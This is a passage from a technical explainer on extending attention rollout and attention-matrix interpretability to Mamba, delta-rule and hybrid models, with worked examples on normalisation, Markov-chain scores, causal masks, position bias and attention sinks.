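A_ij = C_i (Ā_i ⋯ Ā_{j+1}) B_j.

For j = i the product is empty, so the weight is C_i B_i. Weights for later tokens are zero. Mamba also adds a learned multiple of x_t to y_t. This formula omits that term, so an analyst should add its coefficient to the diagonal.

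The layer computes B, C and the decay factors from its input, so the matrix changes from one text to the next, as an attention matrix does. In older state-space layers such as S4, the matrix is the same for every input.

Linear maps produce B and C, and nothing restricts their signs. Each weight is also a sum of n terms, one for each number in the state, and these terms can have different signs and decay at different rates. Suppose a weight has two terms, which start at 1 and −0.5 and are multiplied by 0.5 and 0.9 respectively at each later token. The weight is then 0.5 at the token's own position, 0.05 one token later, −0.16 two tokens later and −0.24 three tokens later. It changes sign with distance even if all the tokens are identical.

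The rows are not normalised, so they can sum to any number. Each channel also has its own matrix, because the decay factors and the step size that scales B differ between channels. Vision Mamba-Tiny, an image model, has 384 channels per layer, while the comparable transformer DeiT-Tiny has 3 heads.

### Adding the convolution, the activation and the gate

In a Mamba block, a short convolution before the state-space layer replaces each input with a weighted sum of that input and a few preceding ones. The SiLU activation function then multiplies the result by its own sigmoid. After the state-space layer, the block multiplies the output by a gate, which is the SiLU of a linear function of the block's input.

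The same three researchers added these steps in a second paper. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the whole block as a product of four matrices:

H = W α Z M.

M holds shifted copies of the convolution filter, α is the state-space matrix derived above, and Z and W are diagonal. Since SiLU(x) = sigmoid(x) · x, Z holds the sigmoid values, treated as fixed for the given input. W holds the gate values. Each entry is H_ij = w_i Σ_k α_ik z_k M_kj, so token j affects token i through position j and the next few positions that the filter covers. Apart from the omitted bias terms, the result is exact for that input.

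The extra steps can also give H negative entries, even if α has none. SiLU can go down to about −0.28, and a negative gate reverses the sign of a whole row for that channel. Filter weights can be negative too.

Wolf and colleagues apply the same approach to other recurrent layers, whose core matrices differ a good deal:

| Layer | Core weight of token j at token i | Sign | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
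| Mamba | C_i × decay × B_j, for each channel | Either | Any number |
| Mamba-2 | (q_i · k_j) × decay, for each head | Either | Any number |
| Griffin | Decay × √(1 − a_j²) × input gate, for each channel | Non-negative | Can exceed 1 |
| RWKV, as they analysed it | Exponential weight divided by the row's total, for each channel | Positive | 1 |

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) writes Mamba-2 as linear attention with a positive decay factor. Each weight therefore has the same sign as its dot product. Mamba-2 also normalises after the gate, which adds another diagonal matrix on the left of H.

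In Griffin, a_j is the decay factor at token j. If it were 0.9 at every token and the input gates were fully open, the matrix rows for a long sequence would each sum to about 4.4. Griffin's core matrix has no negative entries, so any negative entries that appear come from the gate or the convolution.

RWKV comes closest to softmax. Its core is row-stochastic, and its gate lies between 0 and 1, so each row of the gated matrix sums to the gate's value. This leaves out RWKV's token shift, which blends each token with the previous one. But among later versions, RWKV-6 has no denominator, and *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) groups RWKV-7 with delta-rule models. An analyst therefore has to check which version of RWKV a model uses.

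### Rollout on Mamba

Ali and colleagues adapted attention rollout to Vision Mamba, which processes an image in both directions:

1. Compute the matrix of every channel in every layer, and add the matrices of the two directions.
2. Average over the channels of each layer.
3. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
4. Multiply the matrices of all layers.
5. Take the row of the summary token that the model uses for classification, and arrange its entries as a map of the image.

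The steps resemble those for softmax. Leaving out the factor of one half only changes the overall scale, but the lack of a fixed row sum changes what the numbers mean. Softmax attention rows sum to one, so adding the identity gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. With Mamba, the balance between them depends on the size of the entries in each layer, and the entries in the final row can't be read as shares because they have no fixed total.

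As with signed attention heads, averaging channels whose weights have opposite signs can cancel those weights, even though both channels carry information forward. The signs are again partly a convention, because negating C, the learned direct term and the block's output projection flips every entry of α but leaves the model unchanged.

Both papers show pictures of Mamba's matrices beside those of transformers and note how similar they look. The pictures show rescaled absolute values, but the rollout formula keeps the signs, so the pictures don't show how much cancellation the formula involves.

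The papers also test a class-specific method, Mamba-Attribution. It multiplies the averaged matrix by averaged gradients, which indicate how the output affects the score of a chosen class. It then sets negative products to zero before adding the identity, so it handles negative values differently from the other method.

### How well the scores perform

Both papers test the maps on ImageNet classifiers. Like Erel and colleagues, they mask the highest-scoring parts of the image first and measure the area under the accuracy curve, here from 10 to 90 per cent masked. They also repeat the test with the lowest-scoring pixels masked first, where a larger area is better. A segmentation test compares each map with the object's true outline by dividing the area where they overlap by their combined area.

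| Method | Test | Mamba, state-space layer only | Mamba, whole block | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Highest first (lower is better) | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | Highest first | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Attribution | Highest first | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Raw weights | Lowest first (higher is better) | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | Lowest first | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
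| Attribution | Lowest first | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |
| Raw weights | Segmentation (higher is better) | 45.1 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| Rollout | Segmentation | 51.5 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| Attribution | Segmentation | 54.2 | 62.5 | 60.6 |

The whole-block version has the best score in every row. The comparison between the two Mamba columns is the sounder one because it holds the type of model fixed. Ali and colleagues warn that such metrics do not establish that one model is more explainable than another. Their first version did worse than the transformer in all three tests that masked the lowest-scoring pixels, and they suggest Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

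Wolf and colleagues then removed components from the matrix and repeated the segmentation test with the attribution method:

| Matrix used | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Whole block | 62.5 |
| Without the activation | 62.4 |
| Without the gate | 55.8 |
| Without the convolution | 50.6 |
| State-space layer only | 53.2 |

The convolution matters most, and the gate helps only when the convolution is present. Part of the convolution's benefit may be specific to this test. Wolf and colleagues observe that it smooths the matrices, and a smoother map would tend to match an object's outline better whether or not it described the computation more faithfully. Running the same ablation on the masking tests would help separate these two explanations, but they don't report it.

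These results don't depend on the Markov-chain theory, because masking tests only the ranking of the patches, and a ranking can be good even if no theorem supports the method that produced it. Multiplying every score by 1,000 or adding a constant to all of them would leave the result unchanged, so good results don't show that the scores are shares or probabilities. They also don't show that a steady state exists or that the rows of the product converge with depth. The component ablation doesn't change how signs are treated, and patches with large negative scores still rank last, so we can't tell from these tests whether absolute values would have worked better.

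### Delta-rule layers

Without a denominator or a feature map, linear attention gives token j the weight k_j · q_i. As a recurrence, it keeps a matrix S as its state and adds v_t k_tᵀ at each token, so that reading with a query gives S_t q_t. Values stored under similar keys interfere with one another. DeltaNet reduces the interference by removing what the state already holds under the new key before it writes the new value:

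S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

The step size β_t lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the old content the layer replaces. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, unroll the recurrence, which gives the weights

A_ij = β_j k_jᵀ (I − β_{j+1} k_{j+1} k_{j+1}ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) q_i.

Their printed formula for the matrix omits the factor β_j, although their unrolled recurrence includes it.

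Take two tokens with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a step size of 1 for both. The second token's query is (0.2, 0.98). Its dot product with the first key is 0.2, and with the second key it is 0.904. The weight of the first token is

0.2 − 0.6 × 0.904 = −0.34,

where 0.6 is the dot product of the two keys. Linear attention would give the row (0.2, 0.90), but the delta rule gives (−0.34, 0.90), which sums to 0.56. The query is positively similar to the first key, and all the vectors are non-negative, so a non-negative feature map would not have prevented the negative weight.

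The first token's negative weight, −0.34, is a side effect of erasing. The layer subtracts 0.6 times the first value along the second key to clear the state in that direction. A query equal to the second key would therefore give the first token a weight of zero. The actual query lies on the far side of the second key from the first, so the layer subtracts more than the first token contributed. The negative weight is not evidence that the first token is irrelevant or counts against something.

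An analyst reading the code can also extract the wrong weights. Fast implementations compute the ordinary linear-attention weights and apply them to modified values. In the example, the modified second value is v_2 − 0.6 v_1, so the extracted weights, (0.2, 0.90), miss the first token's contribution through that value. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the matrix for the original values could interest interpretability researchers, but they avoid it in training because calculating it directly requires a matrix inverse, and the computation grows with the cube of the sequence length. Feeding in an identity matrix of values, as for any other head, gives the same matrix if the step sizes are also held fixed. As with Mamba, a full account of the layer must also include the short convolution that DeltaNet applies to the values.

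The delta rule limits the size of the weights when keys and queries have length 1, as they do in this design. The factors in the formula, read from right to left, each shorten the query vector, and for step sizes up to 1 the squared length lost at token j is at least A_ij². The squared weights in a row therefore sum to at most 1 (0.93 in the example). The absolute weights can still sum to as much as the square root of the number of tokens, or 100 for 10,000 tokens. If the squared weights in a recovered row sum to more than 1, the calculation contains an error or the model scales its queries differently.

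Newer layers modify the formula. Gated DeltaNet, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, multiplies the state by a decay factor α_t between 0 and 1 at each token, which shrinks old weights without changing their sign. With α = 0.5 at the second token, −0.34 becomes −0.17. Kimi Delta Attention (explained in Dborin's *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, 2026) uses a separate decay for each coordinate of the key. This can change a weight's sign, because it shrinks some terms of the dot product more than others. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, so the β in front of the formula and those inside the product need not match.

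### Negative eigenvalues

The state-update matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the key direction by 1 − β and leaves orthogonal directions unchanged. Its eigenvalues are therefore 1 and 1 − β, which lie between 0 and 1 in the original DeltaNet. In Mamba, the eigenvalues of the state-update matrix are the decay factors, which lie in the same range.

This range limits what the layers can compute. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) proves that a linear recurrent model with finite precision and only non-negative real eigenvalues cannot solve parity for sequences of every length. On a long run of ones, the correct answer alternates with each bit, but the model's state either settles or grows past the limit of its precision.

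A negative eigenvalue solves the problem because it lets the layer compute h_t = 1 − h_{t−1} when the bit is one and leave h unchanged otherwise, so h switches between 1 and 0 with each one. Grazzi and colleagues extended the eigenvalue range to between −1 and 1 by doubling β in DeltaNet and replacing each decay factor s with 2s − 1 in Mamba. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best parity scores rose from 0.00 to 1.00 for Mamba and from 0.02 to 1.00 for DeltaNet. On modular arithmetic without brackets, DeltaNet's best score rose from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba's rose only from 0.10 to 0.24. Language modelling performance stayed about the same.

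When the input is four ones, the last row of the parity layer's weights is (−1, 1, −1, 1). All four tokens matter equally, since changing any one of them changes the answer, but the row sums to zero. Setting the negative weights to zero would give an output of 2, which isn't a possible parity.

Negative weights do not require negative eigenvalues. In the two-key example, the first token's weight is 0.2 − 0.54β, where β is the second token's step size. This weight turns negative once β exceeds about 0.37, while the eigenvalue 1 − β stays positive until β reaches 1. Doubling β makes the effect stronger (at β = 2, the weight is −0.88) and removes the limit on squared weights, because at β = 2 the update reflects the vector without shortening it. The eigenvalue 1 − β belongs to the matrix that updates the state, whereas the steady state of a Markov chain depends on the eigenvalues of the token-mixing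 matrix.

Models do learn to use the wider range. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a 280-million-parameter DeltaNet to follow variables through Python sessions that repeatedly rearranged them. Many of its step sizes exceeded 1, and in one head in layer 12 most were near 2. Restricting that head's eigenvalues to between 0 and 1 sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. The model was trained only on state tracking, so one trained on general text might rely much less on negative eigenvalues.

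### Hybrid models

Many current language models combine recurrent layers with fewer softmax layers. Recurrent layers save memory because their state doesn't grow with the text, while softmax layers are better at recalling exact details. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, is a prominent example. According to Sci-Tech Today's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Drops a 397-Billion-Parameter Bomb on the Open-Weight AI Race*, the 397-billion-parameter version has 60 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer.

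*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI with the same three-to-one pattern. The model uses the extension to negative eigenvalues, but according to the paper, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not. The institute released Olmicro, a family of small hybrids, on 1 December 2026, and Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) lists it under Gated DeltaNet. Other designs use fewer softmax layers. *Gated DeltaNet-2* compares recurrent layers within a 31.6-billion-parameter architecture in the style of Nemotron-3 Nano, which has only a few softmax layers. Not every developer has switched to hybrids. The team behind the coding model Mellum 2 tested them but found them slower on short inputs, which the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes to immature software.

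Rollout over a hybrid model has to multiply matrices with different scales. Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025) encountered this difference when they tried to adapt differential attention to Mamba in *Differential Mamba*. Softmax weights lie between 0 and 1, but the outputs of Mamba's state-space layer are unnormalised and unbounded. Subtracting one state-space layer from another worked less well than ordinary Mamba. Their successful version subtracts whole blocks and adds normalisation.

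Suppose a two-token model has three recurrent layers and one softmax layer. At token 2, the softmax weights are 0.1 for token 1 and 0.9 for token 2, while the recurrent weights are 0.9c and 0.1c, where c is the scale of the recurrent layers. Token 1 draws only on itself, with weight 1 in the softmax layer and c in the others. Adding the identity to each matrix, multiplying all four and rescaling the last row to sum to one gives:

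| Scale c | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The recurrent layers barely affect the result at a scale of 0.01, where it is close to the softmax layer's own 0.05 and 0.95, but they determine almost all of it at a scale of 100. All three rows can describe the same model, because DeltaNet normalises its output before the output projection, which cancels c, as in the original differential design. A convention in the code can also shift the scores. For example, Kimi Delta Attention divides its queries by the square root of the key dimension, which makes the weights ten times smaller when that dimension is 100.

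Restricting the rollout to the softmax layers would avoid the mismatch, but in the largest Qwen3.5 model it would discard 45 of the 60 layers. The discarded layers can carry information the softmax layers no longer hold. When *TokenGate* drops a token from Qwen3.5, the softmax layers no longer have it in memory, but the lowest Gated DeltaNet layers continue from a state built over the full prompt.

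As with signed heads, it is safer to compare contributions as vectors. Both kinds of layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, and the arbitrary factor c cancels once the vectors include any gate, convolution and normalisation.

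## Non-negative attention whose rows do not sum to one

Sigmoid attention, Griffin's core matrix and unnormalised linear attention with a non-negative feature map all give non-negative weights, but their rows can have almost any sum. The softmax variant in gpt-oss is similar, except that its rows always sum to less than one. Most of the Perron–Frobenius theorem still holds for these matrices, and dividing each row by its sum makes them row-stochastic. But the top-ranked token can change depending on where in the calculation the analyst divides.

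### What survives without unit row sums

Whatever its row sums, a connected non-negative matrix M has a Perron root r, a positive column eigenvector h (Mh = rh) and a positive row eigenvector u (uM = ru). The root lies between the smallest and largest row sums. Take two tokens with these weights:

M = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.02, 0.08]]

The rows sum to 1 and 0.1, and r is about 0.90. Scaled to sum to one, u is (0.89, 0.11). Repeated steps still converge to this vector from any starting point if the analyst rescales the result after each step.

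M no longer has an eigenvalue of one, so no non-zero vector satisfies vM = v and there is no steady state in the original sense. Total probability also falls. If a walk starts at a random token, its probabilities sum to 1 at the start, 0.55 after one step and 0.47 after two, so they are no longer a probability distribution over the walker's position.

These losses compound with depth. If every row of A sums to 2.7 in each of 24 layers, the rows of the usual rollout, which multiplies ½(I + A) across layers, sum to about 2.6 million. If every row of A sums to 0.05, the rollout's rows sum to about 0.0000002. These factors cancel in the final shares when all the rows in a layer have the same sum, but the ranking can be distorted when tokens in the same layer have different row sums.

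### Normalising each layer or only the final product

Suppose M is the lower of two layers, the output token's row in the upper layer is (0.3, 0.7), and the residual connection is left out for now. Dividing each row of M by its sum gives [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]], and multiplying by the upper row gives (0.41, 0.59), so input token 2 ranks first. Multiplying the original matrices instead gives (0.284, 0.086), which becomes (0.77, 0.23) after division by its sum, so input token 1 ranks first.

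The difference comes from the middle token 2. The output token's attention weight on it is 0.7, but its own weights on the input sum to only 0.1. Normalising each layer rescales that sum to 1.

Normalising only the final product is also a layer-by-layer method, but one whose scaling factors depend on the other layers. To prove this, let M_1, …, M_L be the matrices from the lowest layer to the highest and let R = M_L ⋯ M_1. Let g_0 be a column of ones, and let g_l = M_l g_{l−1}. The entry g_l(i) is the total weight of all paths from token i in layer l down to the input. If all these totals are positive, rescale each layer to

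P_l(i, j) = M_l(i, j) g_{l−1}(j) / g_l(i).

Each row of P_l sums to one, because the sum of M_l(i, j) g_{l−1}(j) over j is g_l(i) by definition. In the product P_L ⋯ P_1, every intermediate token contributes its g once to a numerator and once to a denominator, and the two cancel. The factors at the ends remain:

(P_L ⋯ P_1)_ij = R_ij g_0(j) / g_L(i) = R_ij / Σ_m R_im.

This is the normalised final product. The walk runs from the output down to the input, so g_{l−1}(j) is the weight still ahead of the walk if it moves to token j. In the example, the upper row changes from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.3 × 1, 0.7 × 0.1)/0.37 = (0.81, 0.19), and the lower rows become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying the upper row by the matrix of lower rows gives (0.77, 0.23).

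Normalising only at the end follows the model's arithmetic more closely if the value vectors are similar in size and nothing rescales the intermediate vectors, because a middle token with small weights then passes on a small vector. Normalising each layer makes more sense where the model itself rescales each head's output. Many transformers fall between these two cases, because they normalise the residual stream before it enters a head but carry the unnormalised stream forward.

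The choice of normalisation matters less once the residual connection is included. With the identity added to M, the rows sum to 2 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 0.1. Input token 1 then scores 0.43 with final normalisation, 0.30 if each layer is normalised after adding the identity, and 0.36 if M is normalised first and then averaged with the identity. All three methods rank token 2 first. The order of the steps also changes how much weight attention receives. An attention row that sums to 0.05 makes up half of the total if the analyst normalises it before adding the identity, but under 5 per cent if the analyst adds the identity first. Adding the identity first makes sense only if the scale of A is meaningful, unlike the arbitrary factor c in the hybrid model above.

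### Adding an absorbing state

When no row sums to more than one, an analyst can send the missing weight to an extra absorbing state, which a walk never leaves. In the two-layer example without the residual connection, a walk reaches input token 1 with probability 0.284, input token 2 with probability 0.086, and the absorbing state with probability 0.63. Among the walks that reach an input token, the shares are (0.77, 0.23), the same as under final normalisation.

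This agreement holds in general. *Analytic-geometric methods for finite Markov chains with applications to quasi-stationarity* (2019) gives the formula for a chain that must survive until a fixed time, and *Non-colliding space-time inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) treats chains whose transition probabilities change at each step, as they do in a rollout. Conditioning on survival again multiplies each step's transition probabilities by a ratio of survival probabilities, which here are the g's. The absorbing state adds the survival probability itself, which is 0.37 in the example.

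In gpt-oss, this extra state corresponds to an extra key. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a learned bias in the softmax denominator lets a head attend to no token, and *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that this bias acts as the extra key's score. The model discards that key's probability and applies the remaining weights to the values without renormalising them. The missing weight is therefore the probability that the head assigned to no token.

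Sigmoid weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a row that sums to 0.6 hasn't lost the other 0.4, and other rows may sum to more than one. Dividing the whole matrix by its largest row sum makes an absorbing state possible. This scaling leaves the shares among surviving walks unchanged, but the survival probability then depends on the divisor and has no meaning of its own.

### Rescaling by the Perron eigenvector

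The Doob transform turns a single non-negative matrix into a Markov chain by using its column eigenvector h:

P_ij = M_ij h_j / (r h_i).

The rows of P sum to one because Mh = rh. *Large deviations and the matrix product ansatz* (2026) states that, for a connected matrix without fixed cycles, the powers of P are the powers of M with the same rescaling: (P^k)_ij = (M^k)_ij h_j / (r^k h_i). In a very deep stack of identical layers, the vectors g_l become proportional to h, so final normalisation approaches this transform.

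In network science this construction gives the maximal-entropy random walk, according to *From maximal entropy exclusion process to unitary Dyson Brownian motion* (2026). On a connected, undirected graph, it is the walk whose path is hardest to predict in the long run.

The steady state of P is proportional to u_i h_i and generally differs from u. *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains* (2020) explains what each vector measures. Among walks that have avoided absorption for a long time, u gives their current positions, while u_i h_i gives the shares of time they have spent at each token. Another possible score is the expected number of visits before absorption, which *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024) calculates for the tokens of a language model. For M these expected visits are the entries of (I − M)⁻¹. The four scores for M are quite different:

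| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state after normalising each row | 0.67 | 0.33 | Long-run visits if no walk ever ends |
| Row eigenvector u | 0.89 | 0.11 | Current positions of walks that have survived |
| Expected visits from a random start, rescaled | 0.82 | 0.18 | Visits by all walks, including those that end early |
| Steady state of the Doob transform | 0.997 | 0.003 | Time spent at each token by walks that survive |

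The Doob transform gives token 2 almost nothing because a walk that visits it will probably end there. *Non-Backtracking Centrality Based Random Walk on Networks* (2018) describes a similar effect in uneven networks, where the maximal-entropy walk concentrates on a few highly connected nodes and their neighbours. Attention matrices with one dominant token probably have the same problem.

The transform is also poorly suited to rollout because each layer has its own eigenvector. If h and h′ belong to neighbouring layers, multiplying the transformed matrices leaves an uncancelled factor of h_k/h′_k or its inverse at every intermediate token k. *At the Edge of Criticality* (2016) notes that a Doob transform can use any positive function, not just an eigenvector, and the vectors g_l are the choice that makes these factors cancel.

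### Products whose rows become proportional

Softmax rollout loses detail with depth because its rows become equal. When attention rows do not sum to one, the rows of a product can become proportional while their sizes remain very different. Hilbert's projective metric measures this convergence towards proportionality because it does not depend on size. The distance between positive vectors x and y is log(max_i(x_i/y_i) / min_i(x_i/y_i)), which is zero exactly when x and y are proportional.

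The Birkhoff–Hopf theorem states how strongly a positive matrix shrinks this distance. Kritchevski (2025), in *Alignment in products of positive matrices and Birkhoff's contraction formula*, gives an elementary proof. Let

R(A) = max (a_ik a_jl)/(a_il a_jk),

where the maximum is over all pairs of rows i, j and columns k, l. The best possible contraction factor is

τ(A) = (√R(A) − 1)/(√R(A) + 1),

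and the coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. For M, R = (0.9 × 0.08)/(0.1 × 0.02) = 36, so τ = 5/7, or 0.71. Two such layers have a coefficient of at most 0.51, and the actual value is 0.31.

After ten layers of M, the rows are about (0.357, 0.043) and (0.0087, 0.0011). Both put about 89% of their weight on the first input and 11% on the second, although the first row is about 41 times larger. Half the L1 distance between them is 0.20, so a Dobrushin coefficient computed from the raw product would wrongly suggest that the output tokens draw on different inputs. According to *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013), under repeated steps of one absorbing chain, row i approaches a multiple of u after rescaling, and the multiplier is proportional to h_i.

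Multiplying a whole row or column by a positive number leaves R unchanged, because the number cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Normalising the rows of a layer or applying a Doob transform to it therefore doesn't change its τ, so the guaranteed rate at which the rows align stays the same.

The guarantee is weak for long inputs with a residual connection. If all N tokens give each other a weight of 1/N, adding the identity makes √R equal to N + 1 and τ equal to N/(N + 2). For 1,000 tokens, τ is 0.998 per layer, while the Dobrushin coefficient of the halved matrix is 0.5. Dobrushin coefficients of the rescaled layers P_l are a better choice. These layers are row-stochastic and multiply to the normalised rollout, so the product of their coefficients bounds the rollout's own coefficient.

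### Causal masks

*Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) notes that the Birkhoff coefficient is below one only if every entry is positive. A causal mask rules this out, because it makes the matrix triangular and a product of such matrices keeps the same zeros.

The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are the weights that tokens give themselves. In causal softmax attention, the largest is the 1 that the first token gives itself, which is why the steady state is that token alone. Without unit row sums, the result can be different:

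[[0.4, 0], [0.3, 0.7]]

The Perron root is 0.7, and its row eigenvector is (0.5, 0.5), since (0.5, 0.5) times the matrix is (0.35, 0.35). Normalising the rows first would change the first row to (1, 0) and give the softmax answer, which is also (1, 0). The Doob transform is undefined for token 1, because h is (0, 1) and the formula divides by zero there. Restricted to the tokens where h is positive, it puts all the weight on token 2. These three reasonable repairs give different answers: (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

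The eigenvector isn't a reliable measure of importance here either. If one token has the largest self-weight, every token after it gets a score of exactly zero. For example, swapping the two diagonal entries above changes the eigenvector from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). For a model that predicts from its last token, the last row of the normalised rollout is a better choice because it describes the inputs to that token.

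The point at which the analyst normalises also affects how strongly rollout favours early text. Suppose that every token gives the same weight to itself and to each token before it, and leave out the residual connection. Normalising each layer turns the weights into plain averages. For this case, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the influence on the last token of a long text as

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!,

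where x is the position as a fraction of the text's length and H is the number of layers. With six layers, 68 per cent of the influence comes from the first 1 per cent of the text. Multiplying the raw weights and normalising at the end means counting paths, which gives H(1 − x)^(H−1) and only 6 per cent. An analyst who normalises every layer of a causal sigmoid model could therefore find a strong bias towards the start that comes mostly from the normalisation.

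According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the rollout converges towards the first token under softmax because softmax never sets a permitted weight to zero. Limiting each token to a sliding window slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. When all tokens can attend to a block of K prefix tokens, the rollout converges to the block as a whole.

That analysis leaves out the residual connection. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes it, giving attention a weight of λ_t in layer t and the residual connection a weight of 1 − λ_t. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that as the number of layers grows to infinity, rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of the λ_t is infinite, but not if it is finite. Rollout therefore collapses under the usual fixed weight of one half.

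They also estimated λ_t from the forward pass of trained models and compared the resulting position profiles with measured token influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance was 0.09, which was lower than for fixed mixing and for rollout without a residual connection (0.62). When attention rows do not sum to one, the raw row sum s implies a weight of s/(1 + s), but the sizes of the vectors still affect the true balance.

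### What a row sum measures

A row sum limits how much a head writes to the residual stream. The length of the head's output at token i is at most the row sum times the length of the longest value vector, and it reaches this bound if all the value vectors are the same. If the sum is near zero, the head adds almost nothing at that token unless the values are very large. A large sum doesn't guarantee a large output, since the values may be small or cancel.

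In gpt-oss, this information reaches the residual stream. According to OpenAI, the models normalise activations before each attention block, so this step doesn't cancel the row sum as the original differential transformer does. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) likewise describes the extra term in the denominator as letting the layer shrink its whole output.

The extra term also makes the weights change when every token's score shifts by the same amount, which ordinary softmax ignores. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with scores of 0 and has a learned sink score of 2. The three token weights sum to 3/(3 + e²), or 0.29. If all three scores rise by 1, the sum rises to 0.52, while ordinary softmax would give each token a weight of 1/3 in both cases.

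### Attention sinks

In an ordinary softmax head, each row of attention weights must sum to one, even when the head has nothing to add. Many heads then put most of their attention on one token, usually the first, regardless of its content. This token is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks.

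*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this on small language models by changing the attention formula and counting the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, ran a similar comparison on models with 340 million parameters. Their design, softpick, gives zero weight to tokens with negative scores but still counts them in the denominator, so the rows can sum to less than one.

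| Experiment | Weights | Row sum | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Attention Sink Emerges* | Softmax | 1 | 18.2% |
| | Sigmoid, normalised | 1 | 30.2% |
| | Sigmoid | Not fixed | 0.4% |
| Zuhri and colleagues | Softmax | 1 | 34.9% |
| | Rectified softmax | 1, if any score is positive | 25.6% |
| | Softmax with 1 added to denominator | Below 1 | 16.4% |
| | Softmax with learned term, as in gpt-oss | Below 1 | 8.8% |
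| | Softpick | 0 to 1 | 0.0% |

The two sigmoid rows are the strongest evidence, because the models differ only in whether they normalise. Their prediction losses were close (3.74 with normalisation and 3.70 without). The sigmoid weights were divided by their row sums before sinks were counted, so small weights alone don't explain the low figure. At 1 billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.1 per cent for softmax and 2.5 per cent for sigmoid.

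Zuhri and colleagues define their measure on the raw weights, so a head whose rows sum to less than the threshold can't count as having a sink. This may explain part of the decline in the lower rows of the table. A larger softpick model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did worse than softmax on every benchmark they report.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that attention weights forced to sum to one can require a sink. The task is to output the average of the preceding content when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. If a single softmax layer gave a fixed share of attention to a content token at a position where the output should be zero, the output could be close to zero only if the value map sent that token's vector to almost zero. The trigger position uses the same value map, so it could then no longer include that token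 in the average. The attention must therefore go to the first token, which has no content.

Unnormalised ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, solves the task with no attention on the first token. In a footnote, Ran-Milo extends the proof that a sink must form to any weights whose row sums stay above a fixed positive minimum, as long as adding a token never increases another token's weight. The sink is therefore necessary because the row sum can't approach zero, whether or not it equals one. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink forms in at least one layer and at some position.

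*Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives another explanation for sinks, which is that causal masking and depth force them to form even before training. Its formula explains why rollout concentrates on early tokens. But the formula describes influence accumulated over layers, whereas a sink is a large weight within one head, and equal averaging has no such weights. The two sigmoid models above had the same causal mask but very different sink rates, so the mask alone can't be the cause.

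Relaxing the sum constraint doesn't always remove sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds them at the first token of gpt-oss-20b, where their strength rises and falls from layer to layer. This variation may arise because half of the model's layers use a window of 128 tokens, which often excludes the first token. In the small-model experiments, by contrast, adding a key whose value is always zero moved the sink entirely off the first token, and 73 per cent of heads used the extra key as a sink instead. The extra key gives each query its own score for attending to nothing, whereas gpt-oss learns one constant score per head. This difference may be why sinks persist in gpt-oss.

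*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* attributes the similarity of rollouts across texts to sinks. It splits rollout into terms by the number of attention layers a path passes through, and finds that sinks are weakest in the first-order term. It also tests whether an image classifier trained on maps from other models can identify which text produced a map. For Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy was 28 per cent with the full rollout, 53 per cent with first-order terms and 77 per cent with third-order terms, so accuracy doesn't depend only on avoiding sinks.

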